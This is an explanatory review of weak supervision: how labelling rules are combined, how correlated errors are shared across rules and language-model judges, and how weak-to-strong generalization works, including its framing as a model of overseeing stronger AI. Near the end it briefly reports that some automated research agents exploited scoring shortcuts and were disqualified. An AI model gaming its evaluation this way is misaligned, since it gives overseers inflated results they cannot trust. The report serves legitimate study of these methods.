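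Some rules overlap deliberately. On the chemical–disease task, one rule checked for a form of "induce" between the chemical and the disease, and another checked for the same wording plus an entry in a knowledge base. Several developers working at once can also write nearly the same rule without knowing it. Even a careful author working alone carries habits from one rule to the next. Someone who forgets about negation may write a dozen patterns around "causes", "induces" and "leads to", and all of them will mislabel sentences that deny a link.

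### Declaring the links or learning them

Early versions of data programming let users declare which rules depended on each other, so that the label model would not count the same evidence twice. Ratner and colleagues saw users struggle with this for three reasons. Users without statistical training found the dependencies hard to state. The dependencies changed when someone edited a rule, for instance by loosening a pattern to cover more examples. They also varied with the data, because two patterns that rarely match the same text in one collection may often do so in another.

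Bach and colleagues therefore developed a way to learn the links from the votes. For each rule in turn, an algorithm fits a model that predicts the rule's vote from all the other votes, averaging over the possible true labels. The other votes are partly predictive because they carry information about the true label. If another rule's vote improves the prediction beyond that, the algorithm gives the pair a weight. A penalty shrinks small weights to zero, and the algorithm treats pairs with weights above a threshold ε as linked. With 100 rules and 10,000 examples, the search takes 15 seconds, compared with about 45 minutes to fit every possible link at once.

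The paper proves that the algorithm finds exactly the right pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of unlabelled examples m satisfies

m ≥ (64n / c²κ²) × log(4n / δ)

where n is the number of rules, κ is the smallest weight of any real link, and c reflects how much a rule's own vote adds to the estimate of its links. The requirement grows only slightly faster than the number of rules, even though the number of pairs grows with its square. The proof assumes that a model of this form describes the votes and true labels exactly. In three projects, the learned links raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points:

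| Task | Rules | Links found | F1 without links | F1 with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of diseases | 233 | 315 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | 21 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Polarity of electronic devices | 12 | 32 | 88.1 | 88.7 |

The gain was largest for the disease mentions, where most of the 233 rules looked up names in branches of the same medical catalogue. Bach and colleagues also added copies of a random rule to the chemical–disease set. Without links, the label model's confidence in the random rule rose as copies were added. Learning the links stopped the copies from outvoting the real rules.

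A low threshold admits spurious links and slows the fitting, so Snorkel tries many values and chooses the "elbow", just before the number of links rises sharply. Ratner and colleagues tested this on all 125 rules that participants in their workshop had written to find married couples. At the elbow, the label model reached an F1 of 56.6, within a point of the best setting, and took 8 minutes to fit, compared with 57 at a much lower threshold. The label model built from the best individual participant's rules scored 50.0. Structure learning doesn't account for the whole difference, because the pooled rules also contain more people's knowledge. On the chemical–disease task, the elbow setting added only 0.7 points.

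### A blind spot that every rule shares

Learning the links between rules helps only if some rules are free of the shared mistake. Suppose ten rules label 1,000 comments as spam or not spam, and all ten vote "not spam" on 100 comments that praise a video. The rules are right if fans wrote those comments, but they are all wrong if a company wrote them as adverts in a style that no rule-writer foresaw. The other 900 comments and the votes on them are the same in both cases.

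The two tables of votes are identical, so the agreement rates, estimated accuracies, learned links and probabilistic labels that a computer derives from them must be identical too. No method that uses only the votes can tell the two stories apart, even with a million more comments, so somebody has to read some of the comments. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten adverts. If adverts made up only 1% of the comments, however, the sample would have a 37% chance of containing none.

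Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a version of this result for language models that judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the error can't be detected from their verdicts. But a model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so counting the pairs where both models accept both claims gives a minimum for their shared error without any labels. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but this check could certify only 2% to 11%.

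The check works because it adds a fact from outside the votes, namely that exactly one of the two claims is true. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI judges. Averaging their scores doesn't remove an error they all share, and the error can't be detected from the scores without an external anchor or further assumptions.

### Bounds on the label probabilities

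A small hand-labelled sample can provide a check on rules that make the same mistakes. The method in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* starts from limits on each rule's error rate, which a team can estimate from the sample. It then considers all label probabilities that fit both the rules' votes and these limits. For any group of examples, it reports the lowest and highest possible share with a given label.

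For example, suppose that a team labels 100 random examples and finds rule C right on 70 and rule G right on 90. Allowing one standard error either way, C is wrong on at most 34.6% of all examples and G on at most 13%, which adds up to 47.6%. On the 34% of examples where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The total counts each of those examples once and counts twice any example that both rules get wrong, so both can be wrong on at most (47.6 − 34) / 2 = 6.8% of examples. In the worst case, all of these fall among the 33% of examples on which all the rules vote "yes", so between 79% and 100% of that group must be "yes". The true figure is 95.5%. Adding the copy C′ does not change this range, because the method does not rely on agreement being independent confirmation.

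If there is a 95% probability that all the limits on the error rates hold, there is at least a 95% probability that the intervals for every group and every label all contain the true shares. This is true however the rules depend on each other. A team can therefore search the data for doubtful groups without invalidating the intervals. Limits of one standard error give less than 95% assurance, but the intervals based on them contained the true share every time in experiments on a dataset of animal photographs, with error rates estimated from 100 hand labels.

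These intervals can be wide, especially for small groups. In the example, if a group of unanimous votes makes up less than 6.8% of the data, the permitted errors could cover the whole group, so its interval runs from 0% to 100%. From such an interval, the team can at least see that the rules may all be making the same mistake.

### How often language models err together

Developers now write rules that put questions to language models, and these rules can make the same mistakes even when the models come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42%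 and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter test that accounts for how often each model picks each wrong option. All four models failed six of 46 difficult science questions, and GPT and Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared. But the sample was small, and a comparison with only 12 shared errors was not statistically significant.

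Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what the overlap costs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people each had also judged. If k voters have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. The nine were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

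The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the models' accuracies from their votes, was right on 70.7% of pairs, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote and 71.8% for the best single model. Annotators also disagreed on many of the pairs, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

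Average correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. Suppose that three rules are each wrong half the time, and that each pair is wrong together on a quarter of examples, as expected if they were independent. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from none of the examples to a quarter of them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found such a gap among 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. The estimate is based on 17 problems, so the plausible range is 1.7 to 3.4 times. Structure learning can have the same problem if it looks only for links between pairs.

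Choosing models from different families is of limited help in avoiding shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the verdicts of 15 models from the models' internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

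Basing rules on different kinds of evidence looks more promising. *SALUS* (2026) combines rules to find mistakes in benchmarks that test whether models can turn questions into database queries. Across 298 tasks, rules based on different kinds of evidence had an average correlation of only 0.081. Random votes would also have a low correlation, but removing any one kind of evidence lowered F1, by up to 4.4 points, so each kind contributed something the others lacked.

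### Rules that are less accurate for some groups

Labelling rules can fail on a particular group of people. Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, give the example of a bank that labels loan applications with a credit-score threshold. The rule may work well for most applicants but badly for immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history. In their experiments on census records, one rule was 90% to 100% accurate for one group and 60% to 70% for another. They also prove that a rule's accuracy for one group can fall to the level of guessing even when the true labels are perfectly fair.

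Shin and colleagues measured how much more often the end model gives the positive answer for one group than for another. The table shows this gap in percentage points for models trained on hand labels, weak labels, and weak labels after one version of their correction.

| Data | Hand labels | Weak labels | Corrected weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 21.6 | 47.5 | 42.9 |
| Bank marketing | 12.8 | 54.3 | 12.2 |
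| Online comments | 8.3 | 56.0 | 2.8 |
| Hateful posts | 23.8 | 17.0 | 7.2 |
| Celebrity photographs | 30.7 | 30.8 | 30.6 |
| Photographs of faces | 13.3 | 17.2 | 13.0 |

A gap may partly reflect real differences between the groups, so the column for hand labels is the baseline. Weak labels greatly widened the gap on the first three datasets but made little difference on the photographs, where the rules were pretrained models without a strong bias.

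The correction first estimates each rule's accuracy within each group. Where a rule does much worse for one group, it matches each of that group's examples to a similar one in the other group and uses the rule's vote on that match instead. On the bank data, this also raised accuracy from 67.4% to 84.7%. On the online comments, however, F1 fell from 22.3 to 4.7, which suggests that the model narrowed the gap by flagging hardly any comments. Another version widened the gap on the census records to 89.3 points.

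Fu and colleagues' triplet method estimates each rule's accuracy from the rules' votes alone. If every loan rule relies on credit history and misjudges immigrants in the same way, the rules will agree about them, so the method would rate the rules as accurate and leave the mistake uncorrected.

Hand labels can reveal such a bias, but they contain errors too. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* that annotators' mistakes distort measures of fairness, particularly for minority groups, even in models trained with methods designed for noisy labels.

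## What a model learns beyond its rules

An end model takes the text or image itself as input, so it can use words and shapes that no rule mentions. It can therefore label examples that the rules don't cover and sometimes correct the rules' mistakes, but it can also learn some of them.

### Training on uncertain labels

Researchers call the end model's weighted penalty a noise-aware loss. For the simple classifiers in *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues define it as

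L(w) = (1 / |S|) × Σₓ E[log(1 + e^(−Y w·f(x)))] + ρ‖w‖²

Here f(x) lists the features of example x, w lists the weight that the classifier gives each feature, and the sum runs over the |S| training examples. Y is the unknown label, 1 or −1, and E averages over both values using the label model's probabilities. The last term discourages extreme weights.

If the classifier currently gives a comment a probability q of being spam, a comment with an 80% label adds −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q) to the sum:

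| Classifier's prediction | Loss with an 80% label | Loss with a certain label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.93 | 0.01 |

When a label is certain, the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in it. With an 80% label, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 80%, and predicting 99% gives a higher loss than predicting 50%. Uncertain labels also have less influence, because a comment's pull on the classifier's score is proportional to the label minus the prediction. At a prediction of 50%, the pull is 0.5 for a certain label, 0.3 for an 80% label and 0.01 for a 51% label.

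A classifier that could tell every comment apart would minimise this loss by repeating the label model's output. In practice, many comments share features, so the classifier can't match every label exactly. Suppose that 100 comments contain "new upload", a phrase that no rule checks for. Of these, 75 also trigger a spam rule, and the label model gives each an 80% chance of being spam. The other 25 trigger a rule for innocent comments, and each gets a 20% chance. If the phrase is the only feature the classifier can use, its loss is lowest when it predicts the average label, 65%. It will then give a new comment with that phrase a 65% chance of being spam, even if every rule abstains.

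### Gains over the merged rules

One sentence in the chemical–disease data reads "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." None of the Snorkel team's 33 rules gives this sentence a label, but a neural network trained on the rules' labels correctly classifies it as saying that magnesium caused the muscle disease. Ratner and colleagues report that models trained this way, called end models, had on average 43% higher recall than the merged rules across four tasks. In each cell below, the first figure is for the merged rules and the second is for the end model.

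| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 78.6 → 87.0 | 21.6 → 39.2 | 33.8 → 54.1 |
| Pain reports | 77.1 → 80.2 | 72.9 → 82.6 | 74.9 → 81.4 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 52.3 → 38.8 | 30.4 → 54.3 | 38.5 → 45.3 |
| Married couples | 53.5 → 48.4 | 62.1 → 61.6 | 57.4 → 54.2 |

The 43% is an average of relative increases that varied widely. Recall rose by about 80% on two tasks, by 13% on the pain reports and not at all on the married couples. The average absolute gain was 12.7 percentage points. The figures for chemical reactions are based on few cases. They are consistent with a test set of 51 true reactions, of which the merged rules found 11 and the end model 20.

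On the married-couples task, the end model had a lower F1 than the rules that trained it. The same kind of network also scored 54.2 when it learned from hand labels, so the network may have limited the score. To make the chemical–disease test hard, the team deleted half of the known links from the database and tested only on pairs missing from the other half, so rules that look up pairs in the database couldn't help.

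More unlabelled data can increase a model's advantage over its rules. This may explain the 8.1-point gain from adding documents in the project on pain reports, since extra documents contain more of the phrases that doctors use alongside the rules' patterns. The added documents may also have improved the estimates of the rules' accuracy.

An end model can learn from a different kind of data than its rules use, which is called cross-modal training. The X-ray project had 3,851 radiology reports with their images. The rules used the reports, and the image model was a 50-layer network already trained on everyday photographs. It reached an AUC of 72.0, compared with 76.2 for the same network trained on hand labels. In the weather project, where each crowd worker counted as a rule, a model given only the tweets classified them into five categories with 65.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% with hand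 labels.

Cross-modal training also limits which mistakes the end model can copy. If a text rule labels "no sign of pneumonia" as a positive finding, the image model can't link the error to that phrase because it is trained only on the X-ray, which looks like those of other healthy patients, most of whom have correct labels. But if radiologists tend to overlook one kind of faint shadow, their reports will omit it, and the image model can learn to ignore it too.

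### Why the 2016 theorem cannot explain these gains

The theorem in *Data Programming* assumes that, given the votes, an example's features say nothing more about its label. Its model also gives each rule the same chance of abstaining whichever label is correct. If all m rules abstain, the probability of that row of votes together with either label is therefore

½ × (1 − β₁) × (1 − β₂) × … × (1 − βₘ)

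The two labels are equally likely, and by assumption nothing in the text can change that. The magnesium sentence, like every other sentence without a vote, would have a 50% chance of each label. Using the real balance of classes would change the percentages, but they would still be the same for every sentence without a vote.

The chemical-reactions result is hard to reconcile with this assumption. The end model flagged 23 candidates where the merged rules had flagged 14, and it found nine more true reactions. Only 4.1% of candidates are true, so if the model had chosen at random among candidates that the votes didn't distinguish, it would have needed about 220 extra flags to find nine. Some of the nine may have had a vote too weak to count as a "yes", but that cannot explain such a high success rate.

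The chemical–disease result is much weaker evidence. For every 100 true pairs, the merged rules flagged 58 pairs, of which 30 were true, and the end model flagged 140, of which 54 were true. Only 29% of the additional flags were correct, and about a quarter of all pairs in the dataset are true. Much of the gain in recall could therefore have come just from flagging more pairs, so the magnesium sentence is little evidence of how well the model handles uncovered cases in general.

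Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that training a classifier would bring no gain if the 2016 assumption were true. The votes would already contain all the information the features hold about the label, so an end model could at best match the label model.

They find a similar gap in Fu and colleagues' later bound. For two equally common classes, with equal coverage and error rates, it limits the end model's error to

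(coverage) × 4α(1 − α) + (1 − coverage)

where α is the error rate of the merged labels. If the rules cover 60% of examples and are wrong on 20% of those, the bound is 78%. Using the rules and tossing a coin for the rest would give an error of only 32%. The bound counts every uncovered example as a mistake, so it can't show why a model would do well on them.

### Correcting labels and covering new cases

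Lang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which treats the rules as a teacher and the end model as a student. They distinguish pseudolabel correction, where the student is right on examples the teacher labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, where it is right on examples the teacher didn't label.

Their explanation relies on neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose a rule labels film reviews as positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It wrongly labels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive but correctly labels "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that gives both sentences the same label must contradict the rule on one of them. If wrongly labelled reviews have many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that copied the mistakes would get many other training labels wrong, so it can fit its training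 data better by labelling the reviews correctly.

This argument needs the student to be robust, meaning that it usually gives an example and its neighbours the same answer. It also needs the data to have a property called expansion, which links the correctly labelled examples to the wrongly labelled ones. An expansion of c = 0.8 means that any group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. This has to hold only for sufficiently large groups that a student of the given type could produce.

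Under these conditions, and if the student fits the weak labels closely enough, its error on the covered examples of one class is at most

2αr / (1 − 2α) + d + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half, d is the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and r is the share on which it isn't robust. For example, if α and d are both 10%, r is zero and c is 0.9, the student is wrong on at most 6.5% of examples. Without expansion, the bound would be 20%, so it would no longer guarantee any correction.

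A second bound covers the examples without labels. In the ideal case, with full robustness and perfect expansion, it reduces to (d − α) / (1 − 2α), where d is the share of the teacher's labels that the student disagrees with and α is the teacher's error rate. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of its labels and the student disagrees with 14% of them, the student's error on the unlabelled examples would be at most 5%. A student can therefore do well on cases absent from its training data if they have enough neighbours among the labelled ones.

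Lang and colleagues tested the account on film reviews with a rule that counts the words "incredible" and "horrible" and votes according to which appears more often. The student was a simple classifier built on text representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives error rates. For the student, it shows the worst of five training runs.

| Reviews | Rule, covered | Student, covered | Bound, covered | Student, uncovered |
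|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 5% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 37% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted which class would improve, since the measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. On reviews the rule did not cover, the student did much better than guessing for both classes. However, the test was small and used a two-word rule, and the team could only approximate the expansion because checking every possible group is computationally intractable.

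The student's design matters as much as the labels. Given the same two-word rule, a classifier whose features are individual words can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on any other word. It will then fit its training labels perfectly, but it will repeat all of the rule's mistakes and have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

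### Which mistakes the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this observation into an exact formula for students that learn linear functions of fixed features. They split a teacher's error into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they cannot. In the main case they study, the student's squared error is

(error it would have with correct labels) + (the teacher's error that it can represent)

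The student learns all of the teacher's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. A teacher with large errors can therefore be more useful than one with small errors, if the student's features can't express the large ones. Li and Cai give an example of two situations where the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other because the teachers make different kinds of mistakes.

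A label model tries to weight rules by their accuracy, but the best weights for training depend on the student. Li and Cai prove that weighting teachers by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weighting, measured by the student's error beyond what correct labels would give. Their proof doesn't cover deep networks that adjust their features during training, but experiments show that language models both correct their teachers and imitate them.

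### Weak language models as teachers

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied the problem using a language model as the teacher instead of a set of rules. This teacher is in effect a single labelling function that votes on every example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) uses this setup as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

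They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest.

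On 22 language datasets, covering topics such as ethics and common sense, students almost always beat their teachers. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. On chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered was above 40% when teacher and student were close in size but near zero with the smallest teachers. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

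The students also copied their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and they began to overfit to the teachers' errors during their first pass through the training data. Larger students agreed with their teachers less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to memorise errors.

To discourage the student from copying the teacher, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some datasets, the added term made little difference or did harm, especially when teacher and student were similar in size. On chess, training a chain of gradually larger models worked better than one large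 step. For reward modelling, extra training on unrated conversations raised the share by 10 to 20 points.

Burns and colleagues caution that their students may have seen similar tasks in pre-training, which could make the results too optimistic. They repeated the experiment with image models, using a student pre-trained on unlabelled pictures. It still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap, so the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers in pre-training.

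### What the student already has

Later studies suggest that weak labels mainly help a student model apply abilities from its pre-training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with 154 versions of one language model and 317 of another, saved at successive points in pre-training. Each version learned from a smaller model's judgements of which chatbot answers were more helpful or less harmful. Early versions did worse than their teacher, but later ones overtook it before levelling off. On one dataset, about 90% of the variation in the students' results could be predicted from how easily a simple classifier could read the correct answer from the pretrained model's internal activity.

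In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ask how a student model with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy. They attribute the gain to differences in what the two models have learned. The student can add more to what it learns from its teacher when it is right on examples the teacher gets wrong.

The theoretical models include several versions of this idea. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that has learned a hard, general skill in pre-training and picks up an easier, specialised one from its teacher. If training goes on too long, the student can lose the hard skill. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three other advantages that theorists have given the student: greater capacity, stronger or different penalties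 on complexity, and stopping before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that, in a favourable case with simple two-layer networks, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. With other tasks or stopping times, the student gains less or nothing.

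A model that already has the relevant knowledge may need almost no outside supervision. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no outside labels. On one task where pretrained models are much better than people, it reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while people scored an estimated 60%. But when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the model had no way to guess the preference. A single rule that checks for the word "sun" would have labelled every pair correctly. Even a crude rule can therefore give a capable model missing information about which distinction people want it to make.

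### Filtering labels and automating the research

Training on fewer weak labels can work better if they are well chosen. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate, from a teacher model's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. The student model then learns only from the labels rated most likely to be correct. This method gives a language model something like a labelling function's option to abstain.

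In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 13 billion to answer multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy on five sets of questions was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% |

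These figures also show that a student can score high on OpenAI's measure mostly because of its existing ability, not the labels. By that measure, the student had recovered 81% of the gap before it saw any of the teacher's labels, and random weak labels raised this only to 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the student's starting point. By their measure, random weak labels achieved 12% of the gain from correct labels, and trusted labels achieved 96%.

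For five of eight pairs of models on these questions, training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct ones. It was better for one pair and worse for two. Filtering made less difference on competition mathematics, where a teacher that solved about 4% of the problems gave two larger students 73% and 84% of the available gain without filtering, and over 90% with it. The method still needs correct labels, because the small network learns from labelled questions in a related dataset. It also becomes less reliable when the type of task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

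The AI company Anthropic used the same problem to test whether AI agents can do research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on the Claude Opus 4.6 model then worked for five days, which cost about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

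Several of the agents' methods resemble weak supervision. One, which recovered 78%, estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of examples. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the untrained student's prediction, trains the student on the result, and repeats. This is close to the Dawid–Skene method, with the student as a second labeller. Another method recovered 75% by keeping only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data.

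The 97% is not directly comparable to what a team without correct labels could achieve. The students never trained on correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against those labels. Some agents exploited shortcuts, such as choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

Tests on other tasks better show how general the methods are. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened results on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the gain was half a point, within the range of chance. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the untrained model's weak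 preferences between answers, which gave the method little to correct the labels with.

### When the student does worse than its teacher

Most of these experiments draw the teacher's and student's training data from similar sources. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then used it to label distorted ones, covering 19 kinds of distortion. On 11 of the 19, the stronger student trained on those labels did worse than its teacher.

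The RAVEN method uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. It begins with the examples on which all the teachers agree, then adds the rest. Without seeing correct labels, it usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, and it improved on the strongest alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. But if the teachers share a mistake, the unanimous examples will contain it, and the student will learn it at the start of training.

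Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot show in general whether a student model does better than its teacher, just as votes alone cannot reveal a blind spot that every rule shares. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels. In one, a student does better than the first teacher and worse than the second, and in the other the reverse is true. The best weights for the two teachers also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. A few correct labels can distinguish the two situations. In their analysis, the number of labels needed to choose the weights depends on the number of teachers and how their students differ, not on how many features the student uses.

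## How many hand labels the rules replace

Published estimates of how many hand labels a set of rules can replace range from a few dozen to 80,000. The tasks and end models differ, and so does the way researchers count the hand labels that a weak supervision project itself uses.

### The crossover point

Let S(n) be the score of a model trained on n hand labels alone, and W(n) the best score from training on the rules' labels and using the same n hand labels to improve the result. W usually starts higher, because the rules label thousands of examples, and S catches up as n grows. The crossover point is the smallest n at which S(n) ≥ W(n).

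Zhang and colleagues built their BoxWRENCH benchmark around this measure. A single comparison with a large hand-labelled set is less informative, because even if the rules come within 4% of a model trained on 20,000 hand labels, 500 hand labels might have come just as close. Finding the crossover point also involves giving both methods the same hand labels. Almost every weak supervision project has some, and a team without rules could have trained on them. The measure leaves out the time it takes to write the rules and the size of the gap before the two curves meet.

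### Snorkel's 3.60%

In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues report that models trained on labels from the rules came within an average of 3.60% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. This is the average relative shortfall across the four tasks with a hand-labelled comparison: 4.2% for chemicals that cause diseases, zero for married couples, 5.5% for X-rays and 4.7% for tweets about the weather. Each comparison uses only one size of hand-labelled set, so we can't tell from it how many hand labels are needed to match the rules.

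In the tweet task, the "rules" were crowd workers. Twenty of them graded each tweet, so the 505 training tweets took about 10,000 human judgements. The result therefore shows how well Snorkel reconciles conflicting answers, but not how much hand labelling rules can save.

### Ten rules against 80,000 labels

Google's DryBell project came closer to measuring a crossover point, because Bach and colleagues trained classifiers on increasingly large sets of hand labels. DryBell adapts Snorkel to Google's computing network. Engineers write rules by filling in short templates, and the system runs each rule on many machines in parallel. As in Snorkel's X-ray project, the rules can use information that the end model can't. At Google, this included web crawls and internal models that were too slow, expensive or private for a live product. For instance, to find content about celebrities, a rule could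 run a tool that recognises names and vote "no" if the text mentions no person.

For a topic classifier, one developer wrote ten rules and applied them to 684,000 examples. A model trained on the resulting labels matched one trained on about 80,000 hand labels. For a product classifier, a model trained using eight rules and 6.5 million examples matched one trained on about 12,000 hand labels. Models trained on larger hand-labelled sets scored higher, by 4.6 F1 points with 175,000 labels for topics and by 5.1 points with 50,000 for products.

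The figure for the topic task is so high partly because the topic was rare. In the test set, 0.86% of examples were positive, and at that rate 80,000 labels would include about 690 positives. Labellers would spend most of their effort rejecting ordinary content, which a broad negative rule can do with little human effort.

The developers also had 11,000 hand labels for topics and 14,000 for products. They consulted these development sets while writing the rules and used them to tune the end models. The weakly supervised classifiers had a higher F1 than classifiers trained directly on the development sets, by 17.5% for topics and 5.2% for products, so the rules added something to the labels the team already had. But on the product task, the team had more hand labels than the 12,000 its rules replaced. It is unclear why 12,000 hand labels matched the rules when the 14,000 in the development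 set fell short. The two sets may have differed in how Google chose or labelled the examples.

Much of the benefit came from models and databases that Google had already built. When Bach and colleagues kept only the rules based on simple patterns, F1 fell to 86.1% of the development-set baseline for topics and 62.5% for products. A team without Google's internal resources would therefore have done better training on the development labels instead.

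Adding those resources to the pattern rules raised F1 by an average of 52%. In a customer story, Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of the Stanford project, presents the 52% as the improvement from using its technology, "without requiring tens of thousands of hand-labeled examples". The topic project had about 22,000 hand-labelled examples and the product project about 27,000, including the test sets.

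### Training on the validation labels instead

A pretrained language model usually needs far fewer labels to learn a task, but neither the Snorkel text models nor the DryBell classifiers started from one. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much weak supervision adds to a pretrained model. It compared five ways of training the language model RoBERTa on the rules' labels, using eight English datasets from WRENCH. The simplest treats those labels as correct. The others try to limit the damage from wrong labels, for example by giving suspect examples less weight.

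Each dataset came with a validation set of 178 to 12,000 hand labels. Earlier studies had used these labels to choose training settings and decide when to stop, but had not counted them as training data. When Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the validation labels, it beat the weak supervision methods in almost every case.

They also tried validating the models against the rules' labels instead of hand labels. The models then barely outperformed the rules' merged votes and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

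The likely reason is that a pretrained model learns general patterns in the language before it learns the rules' mistakes. Early in training, RoBERTa's predictions match the hand labels better than they match the rules' labels, but later it begins to reproduce the rules' mistakes. Detecting when this starts requires hand labels, because copying the mistakes raises the model's score on the rules' labels. A version pretrained on only a million words fitted the mistakes much sooner.

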